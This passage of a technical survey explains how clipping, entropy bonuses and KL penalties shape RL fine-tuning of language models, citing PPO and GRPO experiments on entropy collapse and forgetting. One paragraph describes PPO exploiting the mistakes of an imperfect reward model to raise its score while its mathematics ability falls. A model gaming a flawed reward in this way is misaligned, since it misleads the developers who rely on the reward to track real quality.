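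Removing clipping from language-model training has done much less damage. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) introduced P3O in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. The method samples two responses to each prompt and learns from the difference in their rewards. They used it to train language models to give helpful and harmless replies, with and without clipping, at learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. Clipping gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence from the starting model, especially early in training, though the final reward was slightly lower. The benefit was greater at higher learning rates. Wu and colleagues explain that small steps already keep the ratio close to 1, so clipping has less effect.

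P3O clips the probability ratio of a whole response rather than of each token, so the size of the effect may not carry over to PPO. Its responses averaged about 80 tokens. If every token in a response of that length becomes 1% more probable, the whole response becomes about 2.2 times as probable, while each token's ratio is only 1.01. A limit on whole responses can therefore take effect long before PPO's limit on single tokens. Wu and colleagues measured reward and KL divergence in this test, but not general abilities.

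Zheng and colleagues varied PPO's clip range while training a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Changing it had little effect on the results, and clipping did not keep training as stable as a KL penalty did. Their learning rate was very low, so few probability ratios may have reached the clipping limits. They tracked training statistics in this comparison but did not give these models the general knowledge exam they gave their finished models.

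Jin, Gao and colleagues did test abilities outside the training task. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁶, four updates per batch and no KL penalty. They then tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and IFEval (instruction following). They sampled 64 answers per question and reported the average accuracy and the share of questions that the model got right at least once. The table gives these as "average / at least once", in percent. Both clip limits are 0.2 unless the first column gives another value.

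| Run | Entropy | Mathematics | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 20.4 / 68.4 | 3.6 / 30.2 | 22.7 / 80.5 |
| Standard limits | 0.018 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 12.4 / 34.6 | 29.8 / 70.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 / 72.0 | 9.4 / 34.9 | 30.5 / 70.5 |
| Upper limit 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 / 73.8 | 5.9 / 32.4 | 31.4 / 66.2 |
| Lower limit 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 / 67.8 | 11.4 / 32.0 | 28.1 / 66.9 |
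| Lower limit 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 / 69.4 | 8.6 / 34.6 | 30.0 / 69.1 |

Removing clipping barely changed the mathematics scores. Average accuracy on programming and IFEval rose above the starting model's in every run, so by the usual measure there was no forgetting. However, the starting model scored poorly on both, and some of the gain may come from learning to produce complete, orderly answers.

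The "at least once" scores on IFEval do show a loss. The starting model met 80.5% of the instructions at least once in 64 attempts. Training lowered this by about ten points both with standard clipping and with none, so clipping at the standard limits did not prevent the loss. The model became more reliable on average, but it failed in all 64 attempts on some instructions it could previously meet.

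Jin, Gao and colleagues conclude that removing clipping doesn't destabilize GRPO when there are few updates per batch. That seems right for this set-up, but they chose each checkpoint by its score on one of the mathematics benchmarks, so a collapse late in training would not appear in the results. They also report one result per setting, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret. And they did not remove clipping at the higher learning rates where it helped in P3O.

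They also varied the number of updates per batch while keeping the standard clipping limits. Going from one update to four raised the training reward but added less than a point to average mathematics accuracy on the test questions, and the "at least once" score fell from 74.4 to 71.3. With Llama 3.1 8B, average mathematics accuracy fell from 26.0 to 21.4. Clipping therefore didn't eliminate the harm from reusing samples, and making fewer updates per batch may work better than adjusting the limits.

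### How the two limits affect entropy

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) show in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* that, as a side effect of clipping, the upper limit on the probability ratio lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it.

At most positions in a text, a language model gives one token nearly all the probability. Suppose this token has a probability of 0.90 and the rest share 0.10. If an update raises the leading token to 0.93, its ratio is only 1.03. The other tokens' combined probability falls to 0.07, so their ratios average 0.7, which is below the lower limit. When a sample of one of these rare tokens has a negative advantage, clipping then stops that sample from lowering the token's probability further, which keeps entropy higher.

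If an update instead lowers the leading token's probability to 0.87, its ratio is 0.97. The other tokens' combined probability rises to 0.13, and their ratios average 1.3, which is above the upper limit. Samples of rare tokens with positive advantages then stop raising those tokens' probabilities. The upper limit therefore restricts how far rare tokens' probabilities can rise, which keeps entropy lower. In both cases the leading token's ratio stays within the limits, so clipping doesn't affect its samples.

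Park and colleagues make this precise for random rewards, where any consistent change in entropy must come from clipping. Define a token's rarity as $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, so that entropy $S$ is the average rarity of the tokens the policy produces. For a simplified update rule, the change in entropy in one step is approximately

$$\Delta S \approx c\,\big[\,p_{\mathrm{low}}\,(h_{\mathrm{low}} - S)\;-\;p_{\mathrm{high}}\,(h_{\mathrm{high}} - S)\,\big].$$

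Here $p_{\mathrm{low}}$ is the probability that a sampled token's ratio is below the lower limit, and $h_{\mathrm{low}}$ is the average rarity of such tokens. The other pair gives the same quantities for the upper limit, and $c$ is a positive constant that grows with the learning rate and the size of the advantages. When the tokens outside these limits are rarer than average, both brackets are positive, so clipping at the lower limit raises entropy and clipping at the upper limit reduces it.

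The result depends on one token dominating the distribution. Park and colleagues checked how often this happens in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model working on GSM8K problems. The most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and 92% after 360 steps. As a control, they used random rewards to train a randomly initialized model, whose token probabilities were nearly uniform. Its entropy stayed roughly constant, as the theory implies.

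The theory also assumes a separate adjustable score for every token in every situation, and a simpler optimizer than Adam. To test it under realistic conditions, the researchers saved a Qwen model and its optimizer after one update, then repeated the second update with neither limit, each limit alone, and both. On its own, the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 and the upper limit lowered it by 0.0016. These changes are small, but they come from a single update. Because the upper limit's effect was about three times as large, equal limits should lower entropy overall, and they did in longer runs with random rewards on Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. The clipping rule, as well as the reward, may therefore cause some of the entropy collapse in ordinary training.

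### Why developers use unequal limits

The original PPO and GRPO use the same clip range on both sides. DAPO introduced unequal limits, raising the upper range to 0.28, after its developers found that this reduced entropy collapse. A token with probability 0.01 can then rise to 0.0128 in one batch, instead of 0.012 with a range of 0.2. The difference compounds, so after eighteen batches at the limit, the token would reach 0.85 instead of 0.27.

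Park and colleagues tested a more extreme version by removing one limit while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model on mathematics, with three runs per setting. They sampled 32 answers per question on four mathematics benchmarks. With both limits at 0.2, the model solved 53.5% of the problems at least once, and its average accuracy was 38.0%. Removing the upper limit raised the share of problems solved at least once to 58.5% but left average accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%. Removing the lower limit reduced the two figures to 50.2% and 35.6%.

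Removing either limit may also have made training less reliable. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the standard deviation of average accuracy across the three runs was 2.0 points with both limits, 11.0 without the upper limit and 12.5 without the lower one. With only three runs, a single bad run could account for each of the larger figures, but clipping is supposed to prevent occasional bad runs. Raising the upper limit moderately is safer than removing it.

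The results from Jin, Gao and colleagues follow the same pattern. Entropy was 0.37 before training and fell to 0.018 with equal limits, but rose to 0.539 when they raised the upper range to 0.28. Widening the lower range to 0.28 gave 0.016, slightly lower than with equal limits, and tightening it to 0.12 gave 0.047. Removing both limits gave 0.067, which is higher than with equal limits, as expected if the upper limit has the stronger effect.

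But higher entropy did not preserve more general ability. With the raised upper limit, average programming accuracy was 5.9%, less than half the 12.4% with equal limits. The share of IFEval tasks that the model got right at least once was 66.2%, four points lower than with equal limits. Programming accuracy may have been lower because the tests sampled answers at the model's full entropy, and a single unlikely token can break a program. Sampling more conservatively might narrow the gap. Entropy bonuses raise entropy more directly, so they could have the same drawback.

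Other methods control entropy by choosing which tokens to hold back without relying on the ratio. Jin, Gao and colleagues compared several in the same set-up:

- **Clip-Cov** removes the gradient for a small share of tokens that combine high probability with high advantage, since reinforcing them concentrates the distribution most.
- **KL-Cov** applies a KL penalty to such tokens instead.
- **Rand-Pos-Clip** removes the gradient for the same share of tokens as Clip-Cov, but picks them at random from those with positive advantages.
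- **Positive-Advantage Reweighting**, their own proposal, gives all tokens with positive advantages less weight when entropy is below a target and more when it is above.

All four ended with higher entropy than standard clipping, and their average mathematics accuracy was between 43.5% and 45.7%. The random method averaged 44.9% and Clip-Cov 45.0%, so selecting tokens carefully added little to average accuracy. None of the four reduced the drop in IFEval performance. The models got between 66.1% and 69.5% of the IFEval tasks right at least once, compared with 70.4% under standard clipping and 80.5% before training.

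## Entropy bonuses

An entropy bonus rewards the agent for spreading probability over more actions, so that it keeps trying alternatives during training. This can help the policy find better solutions, but it doesn't pull the policy toward the starting model, and in the best available test it did not reduce forgetting. A KL penalty includes an entropy bonus and also pulls the policy toward the starting model.

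### What the bonus does to each action

Suppose the text game has a second exit, to the south, which always works once the agent learns to step around the trapdoor. The agent's first few attempts end in the trapdoor, so PPO makes *go south* less probable. The agent tries it less often and may stop trying it altogether before it finds the better route. An entropy bonus slows this down by penalizing the agent for dropping any action completely.

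The bonus is the term $c_2\,S[\pi]$ in the PPO objective. If the policy computes its probabilities $p_k$ by applying a softmax to logits $z_k$, the gradient of the entropy $S$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial z_k} = -\,p_k\,(\log p_k + S).$$

The gradient of the entropy $S$ with respect to an action's logit is negative if the action's probability is above $e^{-S}$ and positive if it is below. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, entropy is 0.36 and the threshold is 0.70. The three gradients are −0.227, 0.185 and 0.042, so the bonus lowers the most likely action's logit and raises the other two.

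The ordinary policy gradient for an action is $p_k(r_k - J)$, where $p_k$ is the action's probability, $r_k$ is its reward and $J$ is the policy's average reward. The entropy bonus has the same effect as adding $-c_2\log p_k$ to each action's reward, so rarer actions gain more. With $c_2 = 0.01$, an action with probability 0.01 gains 0.046 and one with probability 0.90 gains 0.001. A bonus of this size can keep an action in use when it is, or so far seems, slightly worse than the best one, but it has little effect on an action that seems to lose the whole game.

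### Entropy collapse in language models

Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, entropy often falls very early in training. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. They used GRPO and several related algorithms, but not PPO. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps, and little of either came after step 800.

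Cui and colleagues also found that the curve $R = -a\,e^{S} + b$ related accuracy $R$ to entropy $S$ within each run, with $a$ and $b$ depending on the model and the data. Fitted to the first 36 steps of Qwen2.5 runs, the curve predicted final accuracy 200 steps later with an average error of 0.5 points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming. Its maximum accuracy is $b - a$, reached at zero entropy. They conclude that the policy gains accuracy by using up entropy and stops improving when none is left.

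The curve is useful for forecasting, but it is weak evidence that policies gain accuracy by giving up entropy. Accuracy rises and entropy falls until both level off, and a simple function can usually link two such curves whatever the cause. Jin, Gao and colleagues tested the idea more directly by using a bonus to keep entropy near its starting value during GRPO. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. So a policy can improve without losing entropy, although it usually loses entropy if nothing prevents it.

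The reason for the usual fall appears in the arithmetic of a single update. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, define a score for each token,

$$h_k = p_k\,(\log p_k + S),$$

which is the gradient above with its sign reversed. If an update raises only the logit of token $k$, entropy falls when $h_k$ is positive and rises when it is negative. A real GRPO update on a sampled token also lowers the other logits, and the change in entropy becomes approximately

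$$\Delta S \approx -\,\eta\,\rho\,\hat A\,\big(h_k - \mathbb E_{i\sim\pi}[h_i]\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\rho$ the probability ratio and $\hat A$ the advantage.

For probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the term in brackets is 0.040, −0.372 and −0.230. Rewarding the second token once therefore raises entropy about nine times as much as rewarding the most likely token lowers it, but the policy samples the most likely token ten times as often. The three effects cancel exactly when weighted by token probability, so entropy would stay level on average if advantages were unrelated to probability.

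In practice, a token's probability and its advantage are related. A pretrained model's most probable answers are more often right than its unusual ones, so high-probability tokens receive more of the positive advantages and entropy falls. Cui and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a formula based on the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage, weighted by its probability, and *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the same formula. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger on easy problems, where the model's confidence is better justified. It also varied greatly between tokens. At the first step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

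Entropy also depends on how many updates reuse each batch. In the GRPO runs by Jin, Gao and colleagues, entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter reasoning models with a modified GRPO and also found, in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, that extra updates sped up entropy collapse and generally lowered test accuracy. With a single update per batch, none of their runs collapsed, regardless of the number of prompts or answers in the batch, so a developer who can generate fresh rollouts for every update may not need an entropy bonus.

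### Six commands or 50,000 tokens

PPO's entropy bonus comes from tasks with few actions. The text game has six commands, all of them legal moves, so the maximum entropy is $\log 6$, or 1.8 nats. A policy that spreads its probability more widely tries *look* and *wait* more often, which wastes some time but still produces games it can learn from. Carta and colleagues used an entropy coefficient of 0.01 for a similar agent.

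A language model writing free text chooses among perhaps 50,000 tokens at each position, so its maximum entropy is 10.8 nats. Nearly all of those tokens make no sense in any given context. Suppose three tokens are sensible, with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Changing these to 0.45, 0.33 and 0.22 raises entropy by 0.16 nats. Keeping their proportions fixed and spreading 1% of the probability over the other tokens raises it by almost the same amount. The entropy bonus therefore rewards both changes almost equally, although only the first leads to useful exploration.

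The size of the vocabulary also changes the policy that training would eventually reach. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes average reward plus the bonus gives each action $k$ a probability proportional to $e^{r_k/c_2}$, where $r_k$ is the action's reward. If one action's reward is 0.05 higher than each of the others' and $c_2$ is 0.01, that action is 148 times as probable as any one of them. The other actions together get 3% of the probability if there are six actions in total, but 99.7% if there are 50,000.

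Language models don't get near this limit in a normal run, because most tokens start with tiny probabilities and each training update is small. A token that ruins the answer would also reduce the reward by much more than 0.05. But when the reward depends only on the final answer, a strange word in the middle of a long solution may barely lower it. Small error rates also add up over a long answer. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one such token.

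### The bonus and the KL penalty

A policy can move away from the starting model while its entropy stays the same, as the earlier example of swapped probabilities showed. An entropy bonus can also push the policy away from that model. If every action earns the same reward, training with only an entropy bonus moves the policy toward a uniform choice among all tokens and would eventually destroy the language model. A KL penalty alone would instead bring a drifted policy back to the starting model.

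The KL penalty also discourages collapse, because it contains the entropy. Expanding the logarithm in the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a) - \sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi_0(a) = -S[\pi] - \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_0(a)\big].$$

Subtracting $\beta$ times this quantity from the objective therefore adds both an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$ and a reward for choosing tokens to which the starting model assigns high probability. Zheng and colleagues also describe the KL penalty as acting partly as an entropy bonus.

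The table applies this to a starting model that gives three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Trained policy | Entropy | Average log-probability under $\pi_0$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 (unchanged) | 0.36 | −0.36 | 0 |
| Always the first token | 0 | −0.11 | 0.11 |
| Always the third token | 0 | −4.61 | 4.61 |
| One third each | 1.10 | −2.37 | 1.27 |

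The entropy bonus is largest for the uniform policy, even though that policy has moved much further from the starting model than the policy that always picks the first token. The bonus is also equally low for the policies in the second and third rows, although one always gives the starting model's most likely answer and the other always gives an answer that the starting model almost never produced.

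With an entropy bonus added to a KL penalty, the optimal policy differs from the starting model even when there is no reward. The policy that maximizes $c_2 S[\pi] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is proportional to $\pi_0^{\,\beta/(\beta+c_2)}$, which is the starting model sampled at a higher temperature. If $\beta$ is five times $c_2$, the temperature is 1.2. Even this small increase can make unlikely tokens much more common. Suppose the starting model gives three sensible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.009, and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over 50,000 others. At a temperature of 1.2, the combined probability of those others rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, or about one token in every 57.

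Many recent training runs for reasoning have no KL penalty. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, a penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) leaves it out because other work had found that it had little effect on reasoning or harmed it. Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus keeps the pressure to explore but removes the only term that refers to the starting model.

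### How sensitive training is to the coefficient

Zheng and colleagues added an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 to a PPO set-up that normally converged. They clipped the bonus at a threshold because the optimizer would otherwise keep raising entropy as long as doing so improved the objective. Changing the threshold by only 10% made training fail, and they advise against using the bonus when training chat models on human preferences.

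They object to the entropy bonus because it is fragile, though it worked once they had tuned it. Among the constraints they compared, only an entropy bonus and a KL penalty kept long runs stable. They recommend the penalty because it was easier to use and the well-tuned bonus had no obvious advantage over it. As in their clipping tests, they tracked only training statistics, not general ability.

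Experiments on reasoning models, none of which used PPO, found a similarly narrow range of useful coefficients.

| Experiment | Coefficient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 0.0001 and 0.001 | Little effect on entropy |
| | 0.005 | Stable entropy, no gain in accuracy over other baselines |
| | 0.01 | Entropy explodes |
| He and colleagues | 0.001 | Entropy collapses more |
| | 0.005 | Less collapse, higher accuracy in mathematics and programming |
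| Jin, Gao and colleagues | −0.001 | Faster collapse, as intended |
| | 0.001 | Less collapse |
| | 0.002 | Entropy keeps rising late in training |

A coefficient of 0.005 worked well in two of these set-ups, but in the third, even 0.002 made entropy climb. He et al. found that the right value also depends on the training data, so a coefficient copied from another project may have no effect or may ruin the run.

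This is partly because the bonus's gradient has to offset the reward's average tendency to lower entropy, which changes as the policy improves. Entropy falls if a fixed coefficient is slightly too small and rises if it is slightly too large. When entropy rises, the policy samples more odd tokens and its answers get worse, which can leave fewer correct answers to learn from.

He and colleagues therefore let the program adjust the coefficient. The coefficient starts at zero, rises by 0.005 after each training step in which entropy is below a target of 0.2, and falls by 0.005 after each step in which entropy is above it. The program switches the bonus off whenever entropy is above the target, which allows a coefficient that would be far too large if the bonus stayed on. In their 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, entropy generally stayed above the target while accuracy on AIME 2024 rose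 steadily. They still found that entropy fell faster with this control than in runs with one update per batch.

Sampling rollouts at a higher temperature is another way to maintain exploration, and it leaves the objective unchanged. When He and colleagues sampled at 0.6 instead of 1.0, entropy started very low or collapsed within about 100 steps, and learning was slower.

### Acting on individual tokens

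Since a few tokens cause most of the fall in entropy, several groups leave the objective unchanged and limit the updates from those tokens. Cui and colleagues proposed two such methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov. On seven mathematics benchmarks, KL-Cov raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 38.6% with plain GRPO to 40.6%, and of a 32-billion-parameter model from 45.8% to 52.2%. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3% respectively. Neither method raised average accuracy in the comparison by Jin, Gao and colleagues, so the benefit may depend on the model.

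*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical reinforcement-learning lessons, also favors controlling individual tokens over a global bonus. In one run without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed high but accuracy zigzagged, so high entropy alone didn't produce useful exploration. But in another run, Clip-Cov was followed by an early gain and then a collapse in answer length.

Wang and colleagues ran one of the few tests of this approach with PPO. Their method computes the score $h_k$ for every sampled token and removes the gradient of tokens whose scores are unusually far from average. One version uses the average over the batch, and the other uses the value expected from the policy's own probabilities at that position, which takes slightly more computation. In their main GRPO experiments, they applied the method only to answers with negative advantages, since entropy tends to fall and penalizing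 rare tokens makes it fall further.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. The table shows average accuracy in percent on two AIME contests and on 500 problems held out from training.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 11.4 | 6.7 | 31.6 |
| PPO | 16.2 | 13.8 | 41.0 |
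| PPO, batch comparison | 16.6 | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| PPO, comparison at each position | 17.6 | 15.2 | 44.5 |

The gain of 3.5 to 5.1 points on the held-out problems is substantial. The AIME gains are smaller, and each contest year has only 30 problems. Wang and colleagues call this a simple demonstration. The comparison gives only one result per method, so it would be worth repeating. It also tests token clipping rather than an entropy bonus, and every benchmark is mathematical.

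The clipping method may also make training more stable. Another model, InternLM3-8B, repeatedly collapsed under plain GRPO even with filtered data and tuned settings, but it trained steadily with the clipping.

### Exploration, diversity and general ability

Discussions of entropy often confuse three things an agent can lose. In the text game, an agent that has stopped trying *go south* and so never finds the better route has lost exploration. An agent that knows both routes but takes the same one in every game has lost diversity. An agent that can no longer translate a sentence into French has lost general ability. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, an agent might win every game by the same route and still translate perfectly.

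Low entropy is directly connected with exploration and diversity. The gains that He and colleagues saw when they slowed the collapse of entropy probably came from better exploration. Jin, Gao and colleagues measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences in the answers, and compared it with entropy in GRPO runs at four entropy coefficients from −0.001 to 0.002. The average correlation was 0.88.

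The bonus also reduced overconfidence in those runs. After plain GRPO, the model gave higher probabilities to both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. A negative coefficient made this worse, and positive coefficients made it milder. Reducing overconfidence helps anyone who uses the model's probabilities to judge whether an answer is reliable.

The best evidence on general ability comes from the same group. They took the GRPO set-up from their clipping tests, added the adjustable bonus designed by He and colleagues, and again trained only on mathematics. As before, the table gives average accuracy and the share of questions the model got right at least once, both in percent. Runs have four updates per batch unless the first column gives another number.

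| Run | Entropy | Mathematics | Programming | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37 | 20.4 / 68.4 | 3.6 / 30.2 | 22.7 / 80.5 |
| No bonus | 0.018 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 12.4 / 34.6 | 29.8 / 70.4 |
| Bonus, target 0.20 | 0.197 | 43.1 / 72.1 | 7.2 / 33.1 | 31.3 / 68.9 |
| Bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 / 73.8 | 6.3 / 32.4 | 29.7 / 69.8 |
| No bonus, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 7.9 / 33.5 | 30.2 / 72.9 |
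| Only answers with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 / 73.5 | 3.6 / 26.5 | 33.7 / 62.1 |

With the higher target, the bonus increased the share of mathematics problems solved at least once by 2.5 points, which is consistent with better exploration or more varied answers. It did not reduce the loss on IFEval, where the share was about 70% with or without the bonus. The bonus roughly halved average programming accuracy, and raising the upper clip limit had a similar effect.

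The run in the last row had by far the highest entropy. It also got the smallest share of instructions and programming problems in the table right at least once, and in programming it fell below the starting model. Low entropy alone therefore can't explain the IFEval loss, because the runs that kept entropy high should then have lost less.

The program measured entropy on answers to mathematics problems, so answers to other kinds of prompt may have become less varied even when the measured entropy was on target. Jin, Gao and colleagues measured how uncertain the model was about the words of the prompts themselves, and found some sign that the effect spread beyond mathematics. This uncertainty fell for IFEval prompts as well as for mathematics prompts, though by less, and a positive coefficient helped to maintain it. But across three sets of mathematics problems, this uncertainty had almost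 no correlation with accuracy.

These are single runs of one specialized model trained with GRPO, so an entropy bonus might still protect some ability in another setting. The run in the table that kept the most of the starting model's range on IFEval used a single update per batch and no bonus.

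## Penalties for moving away from the starting model

A KL penalty lowers the policy's reward, or raises its loss, when the policy gives its outputs different probabilities than the starting model would. It pulls the policy toward the starting model throughout training, so it can limit total drift, which clipping and small steps can't. The penalty clearly helps when the reward comes from an imperfect reward model, but it makes much less difference when a program can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether it protects abilities that the new task doesn't use.

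### In the reward or in the loss

PPO for language models usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, token by token. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the reward for token $t$ as

$$r_t = -\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)} \;+\; \mathbb 1[t = T]\,R.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $R$ is the reward model's score for the whole answer, added only at the last token, $T$. The penalty term lowers a token's reward if the token is more probable under the policy than under $\pi_0$, and raises it if the token is less probable. The average penalty over tokens sampled from the policy is $\beta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$.

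GRPO usually puts the penalty in the loss. For each sampled token, the program computes $u = \pi_0/\pi$ and adds $\beta(u - \log u - 1)$. The part in parentheses is never negative, and its average is also $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$. The table compares the two versions for the earlier example, in which training moved three probabilities from 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

| Token | $\pi_0$ | $\pi$ | Cost in the reward, divided by $\beta$ | Cost in the loss, divided by $\beta$ |
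|---|---|---|---|---|
| *take* | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| *unlock* | 0.25 | 0.09 | −1.02 | 0.76 |
| *go* | 0.25 | 0.01 | −3.22 | 20.78 |
| Average under $\pi$ | | | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The average penalty is the same in both versions, but its effect on the policy differs. When the penalty is in the reward, it also affects the advantages of earlier tokens, so a token that leads to later drift from the starting model gets a lower advantage. When the penalty is in the loss, each token is penalized only for its own change in probability.

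The direction of the divergence changes too. If the program treats the sampled tokens as fixed and differentiates the loss version, each token contributes $(1 - \pi_0/\pi)\nabla\log\pi$. Averaged over tokens from the current policy, this is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, the direction that best predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments. However, about half of the average in the table comes from *go*, which the policy samples one time in a hundred. If training has made a token so rare that it never appears in a batch, the loss version has no sample to restore it with.

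Values of $\beta$ from PPO and GRPO aren't directly comparable, because GRPO usually divides the rewards by their standard deviation before applying the penalty. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a coefficient of 0.04 has the same effect as 0.012 would on the original rewards.

The penalty also depends on which model serves as the frozen copy. Ivison and colleagues used the SFT model that PPO started from, so their penalty could not restore anything that SFT had already damaged.

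### The best policy under a penalty

Training with a KL penalty has a known destination. For a given prompt, the policy that maximizes $\mathbb E_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$ is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta},$$

where $y$ is a complete answer. To see why, substitute $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta\log Z$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. Direct preference optimization starts from the same relation between reward and policy.

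Suppose the starting model gives the only correct answer a probability of 0.05, and a correct answer earns 1 while any other earns 0.

| $\beta$ | Factor $e^{1/\beta}$ | Final probability of the correct answer | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 28.0% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 74.2% | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.9% | 2.99 |

At $\beta = 1$, the best policy is still wrong seven times out of eight, because further improvement would add more to the KL penalty than to the reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is almost always right, and its KL divergence is close to $-\log 0.05$, or 3.00, the minimum for a policy that always answers correctly. Lowering $\beta$ further barely changes the best policy, but it weakens the penalty that keeps the policy from drifting in ways the task doesn't require.

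The formula multiplies the starting model's probabilities for equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. Plain policy-gradient training doesn't ensure this. A KL penalty should therefore help preserve variety among good answers, if it is strong enough.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the ordinary penalty also preserves the starting model's mistakes. It proves that if the starting model is imperfect, the optimal policy under a KL penalty in either direction is less accurate than it could be. It instead penalizes only changes in the probabilities of correct answers relative to one another, so the total probability of a correct answer can rise without penalty.

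This accuracy gap depends on how likely the starting model was to give the correct answer. In the table, the gap is under 0.1 percentage points at $\beta = 0.1$. But if the starting model had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the correct answer, the best policy at the same $\beta$ would give it only about 2% of the time. An agent that has to learn commands the starting model almost never produced could run into this limit.

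### What happened when researchers weakened the penalty

Ivison and colleagues tested penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05 with PPO and measured general abilities as well as reward. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a chat model based on Llama 2, and trained it with reward models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. They made one update per batch, so clipping had no effect. That left the penalty and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ as the main limits on drift.

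Accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K fell as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ was reduced. With the smaller reward model, average performance over 11 benchmarks also dropped sharply. With the larger one, performance held up better under a weaker penalty and was best at a lower coefficient. Ivison and colleagues therefore chose 0.05 for the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for the larger, which gave GSM8K scores of 53.0% and 58.0%.

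The likely reason is that a reward model makes mistakes and PPO exploits them. If the reward model overrates a bad kind of answer by 0.3, the optimal-policy formula multiplies that answer's odds by about 400 at $\beta = 0.05$ and by about 10,000 at $\beta = 0.0325$. A more accurate reward model has fewer mistakes to exploit, so a weaker penalty is less dangerous.

The score on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges the replies, was highest at the lowest penalty coefficient $\beta$. The reward models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so a weaker penalty let the policy fit those preferences more closely while it got worse at mathematics. Anyone who tuned $\beta$ on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen the lowest value and missed the loss in mathematics.

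With a suitable penalty coefficient, the category averages showed no sign of forgetting. With the smaller reward model and a coefficient of 0.05, PPO raised the overall average from 56.8 to 62.2. Factual knowledge rose from 55.4 to 56.0, reasoning from 47.8 to 52.0 and coding from 45.1 to 47.7, while safety stayed at 91.8.

Long runs could still lose abilities or collapse with a fixed coefficient. When Ivison and colleagues continued their best run for three passes through the prompts, the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising. But the IFEval score, which measures instruction following, peaked halfway through the first pass, the GSM8K score peaked at the end of that pass, and both then declined. In some other runs, training beyond one pass made the model collapse.

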